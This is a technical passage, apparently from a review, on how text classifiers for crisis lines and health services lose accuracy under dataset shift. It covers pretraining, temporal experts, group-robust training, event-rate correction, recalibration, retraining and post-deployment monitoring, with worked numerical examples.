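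A team at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested a model that predicts whether children with heart conditions will have a short or long hospital stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model processed admissions silently from January to June 2024 and had an average F1 of 0.76, consistent with its earlier test. The main results come from a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, but the team also ran a language model for clinical text. The length of stay is known at discharge, so nobody has to judge the label or look for missed cases.

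| System | Material | New cases | Archive F1 | F1 on new cases | Care staff saw output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIIR | Crisis conversations | 84,832 | 0.64 | 0.62 | No |
| Immune side effects | Hospital notes | 884 | 0.91 to 0.95 for separate parts | 0.76 combined | No |
| COMPOSER-LLM | Notes and measurements | Six weeks of emergency patients | 0.61 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Length of stay | Hospital records | 1,052 | Similar | 0.76 | No |

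The London results were steady from month to month, but each monthly sample had only about 175 children, so the margin of error on an accuracy of 0.78 is roughly six percentage points. Accuracy could easily have fallen gradually by three or four points over the six months without being detected.

### Reasons for small drops

FAIIR's stable recall for suicide and self-harm is fairly good evidence that the tool is robust on those tags. The silent test included new topics and far more cases than most prospective studies do. The training archive also covered five years, including a pandemic, so the model had learned from very different periods.

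But the silent test began in the same month that the archive ended, so its average conversation was only about four months newer than the latest training data. If accuracy had declined steadily from the start, an average loss of two points over eight months would mean a loss of four points by the end. If the loss came from an immediate change in the mix of tags, it might have stayed at two points throughout. FAIIR's developers could distinguish these cases, since about 10,600 conversations a month would let them measure each month's F1 to within about 0.6 points, but they published only the eight-month averages.

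The age of the training data cannot explain every large drop either. GPT-4.1-mini had not been trained on the Boston archive, and its developers had only used a small sample of notes to write instructions for it. Its decline more likely came from the wider range of patients and documents, or from differences in scoring.

Selective publication could make typical losses look smaller than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that F1 changes by an average of −5 points when developers test their models on new cases, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If only the better half of the results reach a journal, the average published change is:

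−5 + 0.8 × 5 = −1 point

Readers would then see an average drop of one point when the average across all projects was five. Nobody knows how many silent tests of text classifiers go unpublished, so the size of this bias is unknown. Large drops are sometimes published, as in the Boston study, but that article also reported a randomised experiment with favourable results.

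## Training methods that help a model generalise

Developers can prevent some of the losses that a silent test reveals, but only if the training method suits the kind of shift. Further pretraining helps with unfamiliar wording, and pooling data from several periods or services helps when the mix of users changes. Other methods are meant to help the model adapt to change over time, set unfamiliar texts aside, or ignore clues that work only in part of the archive. None of these methods can prepare a model for a new labelling rule, because the archive contains no examples of it. If only the event rate changes, developers usually need to adjust the threshold rather than train a new model.

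### Further pretraining on a service's own text

General language models have learned mostly from web pages, books and articles, which differ a great deal from crisis conversations. Developers can adapt such a model to a service in two steps:

1. Hide some of the words in each stored conversation, often 15%, and train the model to predict them from the words around them.
2. Replace the layer that predicts words with one that scores labels, and train the model on labelled conversations, which is called fine-tuning.

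Step 1 minimises the following sum over all the hidden words i:

loss = −Σ log P(word i | visible words)

This method addresses covariate shift between general text and the service's text, but it assumes that the stored conversations resemble the ones the model will later classify. Step 1 needs no labels, so a service can use its whole archive. *Advancing the Prediction and Understanding of Placebo Responses in Chronic Back Pain* explains the reasoning for interviews about pain, where words such as "sharp" and "numb" may appear in different contexts than they do elsewhere.

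Liu and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining on text from Shout, the British text line. Their model assigned each message to one of six stages of a conversation, such as building rapport or saying goodbye. Accuracy, averaged over the stages, was 0.86 after pretraining on all of Shout's text, 0.75 after pretraining on a third of it, and 0.20 without this pretraining.

One run scored 0.20, close to the 0.17 expected from guessing among six stages. Training probably failed in that run, because even a general model should be able to learn that "hello" belongs near the start of a conversation and "take care" near the end. The rise from 0.75 to 0.86 is a more believable estimate of the benefit of extra text. Labels mattered more, since halving the number of labelled messages lowered accuracy by 17 points. The labelled messages came from 169 conversations drawn at random from the same archive,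 so the test did not measure performance on later conversations or at another service.

Pretraining text can cover the right subject but come from a different kind of source than the messages a model will classify. *Predict the Future from the Past?* (Guo, Hu and Yang, 2023) compared BERT with FinBERT, a similar model pretrained on financial text, at classifying social media posts about shares. FinBERT's F1 on the following month's posts was 2.2 to 2.5 points lower than BERT's under each of three training schedules. FinBERT had been pretrained on company reports, analysts' reports and earnings calls, which are much more formal than social media. A crisis line could have the same problem with a model pretrained on hospital notes.

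### FAIIR and the missing comparison

Obadinma and colleagues state that further pretraining "significantly enhances" the performance of FAIIR. For this step, they trained each of its three Longformers for about 24 hours to predict hidden words before fine-tuning. But they report no scores for a version without this step in the article or its appendices.

The published averages cannot replace that comparison because several other things changed between the early trial and the final tool.

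| | Early trial | Final tool |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled conversations used for training | About 30,000 | 422,385 |
| Longformers | 1 | 3 |
| Extra copies of conversations with rare tags | No | For two of the three |
| Priority level added to the text | No | Yes |
| Further pretraining | No | Yes |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The threshold may have changed too. The early precision of 0.66 and recall of 0.53 are closer to the final tool's scores at a threshold of 0.5 than to those at 0.25. The 14-fold increase in labels could account for much of the rise in F1 by itself.

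Reviewers agreed with FAIIR's tags more often than with the original ones, and Obadinma and colleagues also credit pretraining for this. Fine-tuning could produce the same result. If responders sometimes forget a tag, a model trained on hundreds of thousands of conversations will learn which tags responders usually choose and will often supply the missing one.

Pretraining may have made the archive test slightly too easy. The developers appear to have pretrained the model on the full archive, including the text of the test conversations but not their tags. The conversations in the silent test were new to the model, which could explain some of the two-point fall in F1. The effect is probably small, because the model went through the archive only once during pretraining.

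The developers could test whether pretraining helped by fine-tuning another Longformer on the same labels without pretraining it, then comparing it with one of the existing three on the silent-test conversations. They report that each pass through the data takes 12 hours, so three passes would take a day and a half. Until then, the better evidence is a study by Ji and colleagues, which Obadinma and colleagues cite. In that study, versions of Longformer and two other models pretrained on mental health text outperformed the original models in most cases.

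### Training on several periods, services or channels

Pooling labelled data addresses covariate shift by showing the model more of the variety it will meet. It works if future conversations resemble some part of the pool. A group of crisis lines could build and test a pooled model as follows:

1. Agree on one set of labelling rules, and relabel conversations where the old rules differed.
2. Sample the data so that each service has a similar event rate.
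3. Train on every service except one, and test on the one left out.
4. Repeat this with each service left out in turn.
5. Compare the results with models trained on the same number of conversations from a single service.

Step 2 prevents the model from using signs of which service a conversation came from as a shortcut for detecting crises. Suppose 15% of conversations at service A are crises and 1% at service B. A model trained on both can improve its training score by associating A's standard greeting with crises, and then raise false alarms at any new service with a similar greeting. Step 5 matters because pooling usually adds data, and the extra data alone could improve the score.

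Guo, Hu and Yang tested different ways of using data from older periods. Their dataset contained 418,893 posts from 2014 to 2016 that users had labelled as optimistic or pessimistic about a share. For each month, they trained models and tested them on held-out posts from that month and on posts from the next. The table gives the average F1, as a percentage, over 35 pairs of months.

| Training method | BERT, same month | BERT, next month | RoBERTa, same month | RoBERTa, next month |
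|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, all months so far | 67.4 | 66.2 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| New model, latest month only | 72.5 | 67.8 | 74.3 | 70.3 |
| Last month's model, updated with the latest month | 79.1 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 77.9 |

Training a new model on all the months gave the smallest drops, about one point. Updating the previous model gave drops of 2.5 to 3.3 points, but the updated model scored at least 9 points higher on the next month. A developer who chose the method with the smallest drop would choose the least accurate one.

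BERT did worse when trained on all the months than on the latest one alone, which is odd because the larger dataset includes the latest month. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, gained nearly 9 points from using all the months. Training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, may therefore explain part of BERT's result. The test also looked only one month ahead, and a health service would want a model to last much longer.

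More varied training data does not always close a performance gap between groups. Rai and colleagues found that training on Black Facebook users' own posts did not improve performance for those users. A developer should confirm the benefit on a small sample before paying to label a large one.

### Temporal experts

Some models adapt their predictions to changes in the data over time. Liu, Han and Huang (2025), in *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts*, describe one that combines several small classifiers, called experts. It addresses covariate shift, and assumes that new texts will be close enough to some older ones for an existing expert to handle. Training and use involve six steps:

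1. Divide the labelled archive into T periods.
2. Use a language model to convert each text into a vector z.
3. Sort the vectors into T clusters with K-means. This method starts with T provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters settle.
4. Train a router to send each text to the expert for its cluster.
5. Train the router and the experts together on the labels. Expert j also receives z − c(j), the difference between the text and the centre of cluster j.
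6. For a new text, let the router choose the most suitable experts, then average their predictions using the router's weights.

The dates determine only the number of clusters. K-means groups texts with similar vectors, so a cluster may represent a topic that occurs in every period. The experts therefore specialise partly by topic.

Liu, Han and Huang evaluated the model on customer reviews in four languages, holding back the most recent 20% for testing. The model had to predict each review's star rating from 1 to 5. Their main score was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 for each rating, so rare ratings count as much as common ones.

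| Language | Macro-F1, ordinary fine-tuning | Macro-F1, temporal experts | AUC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUC, temporal experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.808 |
| French | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| German | 0.340 | 0.467 | 0.751 | 0.763 |
| Danish | 0.498 | 0.528 | 0.826 | 0.826 |

F1 rose by 3 to 13 points, but AUC rose by only 0 to 5. On the German reviews, F1 rose by almost 13 points and AUC by about one. The experts ranked these reviews only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning did, so most of the F1 gain probably came from choosing rare ratings more often. Developers can often get a similar effect by adjusting an ordinary model's thresholds, and they should try that first.

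The difference vector in step 5 also adds less than it appears to. A classification layer normally begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights W and adding a constant. For expert j:

W × (z − c(j)) = W × z − W × c(j)

The centre c(j) is the same for every text that reaches expert j, so W × c(j) only changes the constant. The difference vector therefore gives the expert no information that z doesn't already provide. Removing the vector did lower F1, to below ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four languages. But the benefit may come from giving the final layer direct access to z, which a much simpler model could also do.

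The researchers also tested the model on European Union legal documents in 23 languages, using documents from up to 2010 for training and documents from 2012 to 2016 for testing. In English, the model had a macro-F1 of 0.575 and an AUC of 0.880, compared with 0.435 and 0.875 for a model trained on the periods in chronological order. The published results for the legal documents do not include ordinary fine-tuning. On the reviews, training in chronological order had improved on ordinary fine-tuning in French and German but not in English or Danish.

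Self-labelling, a cheaper alternative, did worse. It uses the old model to label recent texts, then trains a new model on those texts and the archive. This lowered F1 by 3 to 8 points in three languages and raised it by 3 points in French. The old model's mistakes become training labels, which is a particular risk for a rare class such as suicide.

Liu, Han and Huang warn that medical and clinical data may behave differently. Before using temporal experts, a crisis line should compare them with a single model of similar size whose thresholds have also been tuned.

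### Detecting unfamiliar texts

A service can also keep its classifier and add a detector for texts unlike those in the archive. A simple detector measures how far a new text's vector is from the vectors of the training texts. This method is meant for covariate shift and relies on the classifier making more mistakes on distant texts.

Guo, Hu and Yang combined detection with forecasting. Their method picks out unfamiliar posts and improves the predictions for them by using the model's past predictions. The forecasting step is an autoregression, which estimates the next value of a series from earlier ones:

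s(t) = a + b₁ × s(t − 1) + b₂ × s(t − 2) + …

They report that the detector found the posts that caused the loss in accuracy, and that forecasting improved predictions for those posts and reduced the drop between months.

The forecasting step makes sense for stocks, because a company that investors disliked last month may still be unpopular this month. It would be a poor basis for triage, because nobody can tell from last month's proportion of crises whether the person texting now is in danger. A crisis line could use the detector without the forecasting step and pass unfamiliar conversations to staff.

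In an invented example, 1,000 conversations include 50 crises. A detector marks 100 conversations as unfamiliar, and 10 of these are crises. The classifier flags 34 of the 40 familiar crises and 5 of the 10 unfamiliar ones, for a recall of 39/50, or 0.78. If staff read all 100 unfamiliar conversations, they could find the other five crises and raise recall to 0.88. Lowering the classifier's threshold until staff have the same amount of extra reading might find just as many crises, so the service should compare the two methods.

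A detector will miss most concept shift, because a message that uses a familiar word in a new sense can look just like the training data.

### Features that stay stable across groups

Classifiers often rely on words that predict the label only for a while. Guo, Hu and Yang listed the 30 words that mattered most to a logistic regression trained on the posts about shares. The list included "bulls" and "dump", which express an opinion, but also the company names "kellogg" and "caterpillar". A crisis classifier might similarly learn the name of a school where several pupils were suicidal in one year, then flag harmless messages from that school the next year.

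Two well-known methods try to reduce this dependence by changing the quantity that training minimises. Both need an archive divided into groups, such as periods, services or channels. Let R(e) be the model's average loss on group e, where a lower loss means better predictions. If the groups are equal in size, ordinary training minimises their average:

[R(1) + R(2) + … + R(E)] / E

Group-robust optimisation, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues developed for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), minimises the largest loss instead:

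max of R(1), R(2), …, R(E)

Suppose 90% of an archive is web chat and 10% is SMS. Model A has a loss of 0.20 on web chat and 0.60 on SMS, while model B has 0.28 and 0.35. Ordinary training selects A, which has an average loss of 0.24 against 0.29 for B. The group-robust objective selects B, because its worst loss is lower. B has the lower average loss once SMS makes up more than about 24% of conversations.

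Training a model to minimise the largest group loss protects a service against changes in the shares of groups it already has. As long as the conversations within each group stay the same, the average loss on any mixture of the groups cannot exceed the largest group loss. This guarantee does not cover a new channel or topic. Large models can also fit every training group almost perfectly. All the training losses are then close to zero, and minimising the largest is little different from minimising the average, so the method needs strong limits on overfitting.

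Invariant risk minimisation, from a 2019 paper of that name by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every group. It treats the model as two parts: Φ, which converts a text into features, and w, the final layer that converts the features into a prediction. It chooses Φ and w to

minimise R(1) + R(2) + … + R(E)

on condition that, with Φ fixed, w is the best possible final layer for each group separately.

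If the school's name predicts suicide risk in one year but not in the next, the best weight for it differs between the two years. The model can meet the condition only by leaving the name out of its features. Because the exact condition is hard to apply, developers usually replace it with a penalty:

minimise Σ [R(e) + λ × (slope of R(e))²]

The slope measures how the loss on group e would change if someone multiplied the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1. It is zero when no such change would help that group. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

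The method assumes that the relation between the chosen features and the label will stay the same in future data. Label shift breaks this assumption, because the same message is more likely to indicate a crisis where the event rate is higher. If two groups have different event rates, a good sign of suicide risk will appear unstable, and the penalty may reduce the model's reliance on it.

Unstable features are hard to recognise in an archive with few groups, such as time periods. Suppose 200 irrelevant words each have an even chance of correlating positively or negatively with a crisis in any period. Over three periods, each word has a 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4, chance of correlating in the same direction every time, so about 50 would look stable. Over ten periods, the expected number is about 0.4.

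### Comparisons with ordinary training

Neither method has done well in broad tests on later data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 methods, including both of these, on dated collections of images, news headlines, research papers and hospital records. Performance was about 20% lower on average on data from after the training period, and none of the methods closed the gap.

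Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift*. They predicted deaths, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator from structured data. An ordinary neural network trained on records from 2008 to 2010 lost up to 0.09 in AUC for sepsis in later years. They then trained models on records from 2008 to 2016 with methods designed to find stable patterns, and tested them on records from 2017 to 2019. These models were no more robust than an ordinary model trained on the same years. Giving some of the methods unlabelled records from the test period did not help either.

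These results are a good reason to start with ordinary training on several years of data. They are weaker evidence about conversations, because neither study included any. Crisis lines have some clearly defined groups, such as SMS and web chat. Group-robust training could still help if one group's share is about to grow.

### Prompted large language models

A large language model can classify a text from written instructions and perhaps a few examples, without training on the service's archive. It has less opportunity to learn the archive's temporary patterns, so it might lose less accuracy when they change.

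Guo, Hu and Yang tested this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They gave it one optimistic and one pessimistic post from one month, then asked it to classify other posts from that month and the next. Its average F1 was 66.4 for the same month and 67.5 for the next. The updated RoBERTa lost 2.5 points but still scored 77.9.

The design makes a drop very unlikely for a prompted model. Let s(t) be GPT-3.5's score on month t, and suppose that the choice of the two examples makes no difference. The average drop is then:

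[s(1) + … + s(35)] / 35 − [s(2) + … + s(36)] / 35 = [s(1) − s(36)] / 35

The scores for all the months between the first and last cancel out, so if the model's F1 fell by 14 points over the three years, the average monthly drop would be only 0.4 points. This is useful for a fine-tuned model because it removes differences in difficulty between months and leaves the drop in performance caused by training data that are one month old. A prompted model has almost no monthly training that could become outdated, so its score for each month would be more informative. Guo, Hu and Yang add that GPT-3.5's training data covered the test years, so the posts may not have been new to it.

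The paper describes GPT-3.5 as much less accurate than the fine-tuned models, but the difference depends on which model and training method it is compared with. On the next month's posts, GPT-3.5 outscored 6 of the 13 fine-tuned or otherwise trained versions, including BERT trained on all months. Current models would probably score higher than GPT-3.5.

A 2023 health care study by a different Guo and colleagues found that pretrained models held up well over time on predictions such as readmission to hospital. Those models learned from sequences of medical codes, so the result may not apply to text.

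Gallifant and colleagues' silent test on hospital notes suggests that prompted models can also lose accuracy on health text. Instructions refined on a few archived notes can overfit an archive, just as trained weights can.

Even if one model does decay faster than another, the difference may matter less than their starting scores. If a fine-tuned classifier starts at an F1 of 0.78 and loses 0.03 a year, it takes more than three years to fall to the level of a prompted model that stays at 0.68. A service that compares the two should freeze both on the same date, then score them each month on conversations newer than either model's training data.

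### Strength of the evidence

The ratings below cover evidence from health text only. A method with a weak rating may have worked well on other material.

| Method | Shift addressed | Data needed | Evidence in health text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | Covariate shift from general text to the service's own | Unlabelled conversations, plus labels for fine-tuning | Moderate within one archive (Shout); weak for later or outside data |
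| Training on several periods, services or channels | Covariate shift in users and topics | Labelled text from each source, under shared rules | Weak; the main comparison used posts about shares |
| Temporal experts | Covariate shift over time | Labelled, dated text | None; tests used reviews and legal documents |
| Detecting unfamiliar texts | Covariate shift in individual conversations | Archived text and staff to read what the detector finds | None; the test used posts about shares |
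| Group-robust optimisation | Changes in the shares of known groups | Labelled text divided into groups | None for conversations; no clear gain in tests that included hospital records |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Clues whose relation to the label varies between groups | Labelled text from many groups with similar event rates | None for conversations; no clear gain in tests that included hospital records |
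| Prompted large language models | Covariate shift in topics and wording | Instructions or a few examples, plus labelled text for testing | Weak; one silent test on hospital notes found a large drop |

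## Adjusting, retraining and monitoring a deployed classifier

When only the event rate has changed, a service can correct a classifier's probabilities with a simple formula, without changing the model. Recalibration requires new labels. Retraining requires more of them, and the retrained model then has to go through another silent test. A service can avoid unnecessary labelling and testing by finding out what has changed before choosing a repair.

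### Correcting for a new event rate

Let π be the event rate in the training data, π′ the event rate in use, and p the model's probability for a text. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a general formula for the corrected probability. For a single yes-or-no label, it is the odds correction from Bayes' rule, rewritten for probabilities:

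p′ = p × (π′/π) / [p × (π′/π) + (1 − p) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

CMD-1 learned from an archive with an event rate of 32%, while 0.55% of live patient messages were crises. For a score of 0.50, π′/π is 0.0172 and (1 − π′)/(1 − π) is 1.46, so:

p′ = 0.50 × 0.0172 / (0.50 × 0.0172 + 0.50 × 1.46) ≈ 0.012

The correction doesn't change the ranking of the messages, so AUC stays the same, and a service can get identical flags by moving the threshold instead. CMD-1's panel would accept 20 false alarms to avoid one missed crisis, which justifies a flag whenever the probability of a crisis is above 1/21, or 0.048. The last column of the table gives the uncorrected score that corresponds to this probability.

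| Event rate in use | Corrected value of a 0.50 score | Uncorrected score that means 0.048 |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (archive) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5.4% (live messages that passed the filter) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.55% (all live patient messages) | 0.012 | 0.81 |

The formula assumes label shift, which means the texts within each class are the same as before. Saerens and colleagues point out that this requires developers to have chosen training cases by label alone. CMD-1's keyword filter breaks this condition because it selects messages by content. Every message in the archive had passed the filter, but most of the messages counted in the 0.55% figure had not, and the model never scored them. The right event rate for messages that reached the model is 5.4%, and with that rate the formula gives 0.11 instead of 0.012.

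Even 0.11 is probably too low. CMD-1's developers reported that live probabilities above 0.5 were reasonably close to the observed frequencies without any correction. The live negatives were easier than the archive's, so a high score was stronger evidence of a crisis than it had been in the archive. Correcting only for the event rate would have made these probabilities less accurate.

Tests on structured health data also give mixed results. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, trained models on five sets of patients, with dengue rates ranging from 16% to 61%. Adjusting for the event rate improved calibration in only 20 of 28 combinations of training and test data. AUC fell as low as 0.55 on new datasets, compared with 0.74 or more on the models' own data. Label shift alone leaves AUC unchanged, so a large fall suggests that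 the formula's assumption is false.

The correction can also fix a model whose training distorted the event rate. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026), Otabor, Hassan and colleagues tested a released model on 45,878 patients. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, the model's average predicted risk was 40%, but 5% of patients had the condition. They multiplied the predicted odds of each condition by the odds of having it in the training data, which is the formula above with π set to 50%. This largely corrected the probabilities and required no local labels.

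### Estimating the new event rate without labels

A service rarely knows its current event rate, because knowing it would take labels. The share of messages that the model flags is a poor substitute, since it includes false alarms. But if recall and specificity have stayed the same, the service can work backwards:

event rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

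A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 flags 13.5% of messages when 5% of them are crises. If it starts to flag 17%, the estimated crisis rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 10%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this calculation to any number of classes and call it black-box shift estimation. It works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. But the mix of texts within each class must be unchanged, every class in the new data must also occur in the training data, and the classifier must be able to tell the classes apart. For a single yes-or-no label, this last condition means that recall must differ from the false-positive rate. The closer the two are, the larger the error in the estimate.

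When events are rare, the method is very sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. At an event rate of 0.55%, an error of one percentage point in this classifier's false-positive rate moves the estimate by 1.4 percentage points, more than twice the event rate.

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, uses the scores themselves instead of a count of flags. Saerens and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to four steps:

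1. Take the training event rate as the first estimate.
2. Correct the score of every new message with the formula, using the current estimate as π′.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the training rate was 30%, and 150 of 1,000 new messages score 0.80 while the other 850 score 0.10. The average score is 0.205, so the second estimate of the rate is 20.5%. Correcting the original scores for that rate and averaging again gives 15.9%. The next round gives 13.6%, and the estimate eventually settles at about 10%.

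In a test on artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on two classes of equal size, then applied it to data in which one class made up 10% of cases. EM estimated that share at 14.7%, and a method based on the classifier's error rates, like the calculation from flags, estimated it at 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true rate. But a manager who used that estimate to plan staffing would have overestimated the number of cases by almost half.

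EM depends on well-calibrated scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that EM with a calibrated classifier outperformed black-box methods in the experiments in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019). *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts both approaches as state of the art, but notes that later work rarely mentions EM's need for a reasonably accurate classifier.

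Prompted language models have no training event rate to start from, so Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, used the model's average prediction on unlabelled texts instead. They tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option the user offers, on five public datasets, none of them about health, while artificially changing the share of each class. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. EM lowered the error by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, but had no clear effect on the other three datasets. Jev's error on hate speech was 28 points before any shift. Recalibrating with labels reduced the error far more than EM did.

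Each of these methods depends on a main assumption that the method itself can't be used to check. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes the condition that texts within each class stay unchanged as difficult to fulfil or verify. In the example where a new use of "isolated" raises the share of flagged messages from 13.5% to 15.4%, the event rate stays at 5%, but the rate calculated from the flags is 7.7%. The service would wrongly report a 54% rise in crises, and adjusting the scores to match the higher rate would produce even more false alarms.

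### Recalibrating on fresh labels

With a random sample of newly labelled conversations, a service can fit the correction to what actually happened. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

log odds(new) = a + b × log odds(old)

The event-rate formula is the special case in which b is 1 and the two event rates determine a. It moves every score by the same amount on this scale, so it cannot correct scores that are spread too widely or too narrowly. Otabor and colleagues found values of b from 0.56 to 1.36 for individual heart conditions. A value of 0.56 means that the model's scores were spread too widely.

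The sample has to represent all conversations. If staff label all 135 flagged messages out of 1,000 but only every tenth unflagged one, each unflagged message should count ten times in the fit. Otherwise crises will be overrepresented and the new probabilities will be too high.

A service can use the same labels to reset its threshold. For a recall of 0.85, it can choose the highest threshold that catches 85 of 100 labelled crises. Sampling error alone gives this recall a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.91, and choosing the threshold on the same cases can make the estimate somewhat too high, so the service should check the result on a later sample. FAIIR's adjusted thresholds, for example, slightly lowered F1 in its silent test.

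Automatic recalibration can be harmful. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method for handling changes in imaging equipment that assumes the event rate stays roughly the same. The article advises against using the method for automatic recalibration when the cause of the shift is unclear. EM makes the opposite assumption, that only the event rate has changed. If scores rose, the first method would remove the rise as a fault, while EM would treat it as a real increase in crises, and only labels can show which is right.

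### Retraining

A service has to retrain its model to teach it new words or labels, because recalibration and a new threshold can't do this. It can retrain on all its data so far or on a recent window. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a three-year window for loan data, in which a model trained on loans from 2012 to 2014 scores those issued in 2015.

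Training only on a window of recent conversations reduces the influence of old labelling rules sooner than training on the whole archive. Suppose a crisis line receives 50 conversations about racist insults a month and has 16 months of them, 800 in all, labelled as bullying under its old rules. It then starts labelling new ones as racism. If it trains on everything, the new conversations will outnumber the old ones only after 16 months. With a 12-month window, they will do so after six months.

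But a window also discards examples of rare problems. FAIIR's rarest tag applied to about 2,800 conversations in 62 months, so a one-year window would hold only about 540. If a service has the resources to relabel old conversations under the new rules, it can keep them all.

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, measured how regular retraining affected a BERT classifier that predicted which questions would attract many views on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. When they trained it only once, its AUC fell over 52 weeks from about 0.76 to below 0.45, so by the end it tended to rank unpopular questions above popular ones. When they retrained it every 13 weeks on all the data so far, its AUC mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, rising to about 0.80 at each retraining.

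This result comes from software questions, not health text, and interest in software questions probably changes much faster than the way people describe distress. The experiment compared only quarterly retraining with no retraining, so it cannot show whether monthly or yearly retraining would have worked as well, or whether a window of recent data would have been better than cumulative data. AUC fell by at least 10 points between retraining dates, so even the quarterly schedule left the classifier out of date much of the time.

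*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025), a study of network traffic, argues that periodic retraining uses a lot of resources and is usually unnecessary because the data have not changed. For a health service, the main costs would be labelling and repeated testing.

Health research offers little guidance on how often to retrain a classifier. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only 18 studies of medical AI after its development, and most did not directly study live monitoring. In one of them, Chi and colleagues found that calibration could worsen while the ranking of patients stayed relatively stable, a problem that recalibration may solve without retraining. In another, Subasri and colleagues tied retraining to detecting harmful shifts rather than to a fixed date. The review describes no comparison of quarterly, yearly and event-driven retraining.

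Whatever the schedule, a service should replace the old model only if the new one does better on cases more recent than either model's training data. Suppose both models score conversations that include 200 crises. The new model catches 24 that the old one missed, but misses 10 that the old one caught. Recall rises by 14/200, or 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 13. Clinicians should still read the 10 newly missed cases before the switch, because the new model may be worse at recognising a particular kind of crisis.

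### Alarms on texts and scores

Monitoring without labels takes little work because a program can track message length, unknown words, the share of messages in each language, average scores and the number of flags every day. Lipton and colleagues recommend comparing the model's outputs over time instead of the texts, since a test on one number per message needs far less data than a test on thousands of words. If label shift is the only possible change, the distribution of outputs changes exactly when the class shares do.

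Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose treating monitoring as a series of formal tests. One kind asks whether the data have changed at all. Another asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ:

performance before − performance now > τ

Both questions are necessary because a statistically significant change can be harmless. With 100,000 messages a month, a rise from 13.5% to 14.0% in the share flagged is more than three standard errors, but few services would need to act on it.

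Running many tests produces frequent false alarms. If a service runs 20 independent tests every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in a week when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the service can expect 52 false alarms a year. Lowering each test's false alarm rate to 0.25% cuts the weekly chance to about 5%, but the chance of at least one in a year is still 93%. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms across many repeated tests. Stricter tests take longer to detect real changes, so a service also needs to limit the number of things it tracks.

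Alarms that don't use labelled data can also miss a serious failure. Suppose that, for the classifier that flags 13.5% of messages, the event rate rises from 5% to 8% and recall falls from 0.80 to 0.54, while the false-positive rate stays at 10%. The model still flags 13.5% of messages, so an alarm based on the number of flags would not go off, even though the model now misses 37 people in crisis per 1,000 messages instead of 10.

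The service therefore needs labelled audits even when no alarm has gone off. Detecting a fall in recall from 0.80 to 0.70 with 80% probability takes about 110 true crises, if the service accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and knows the earlier recall precisely. Finding that many in a random sample would take about 2,200 messages at an event rate of 5%, and 20,000 at CMD-1's rate. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the scarcity of labels remains an open problem and suggest methods that choose the most informative cases to label. These methods may find errors faster, but the service has to correct for how it chose the cases before it can estimate recall.

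### When the model influences its own labels

Once staff see a classifier's tags, the tags influence how they label conversations. If the service trains the next model on those labels, the new model can inherit the old one's mistakes. This feedback loop may not show up in the usual performance figures.

In an invented example, responders working alone record a bullying tag in 90% of the conversations where it belongs. The service then introduces a model with a true recall of 0.80. Responders accept 98% of its correct suggestions. When it misses bullying, they rely on it and add the tag only 60% of the time. Staff now record the tag in:

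0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.904

The total number of tags has hardly changed, so it looks normal. But staff now leave the tag off 40% of the conversations that the model missed, up from 10%, and the next model will learn to classify those untagged conversations as not about bullying. The current model also appears better than it is when measured against the staff's labels, with a recall of 0.784/0.904, or 0.87.

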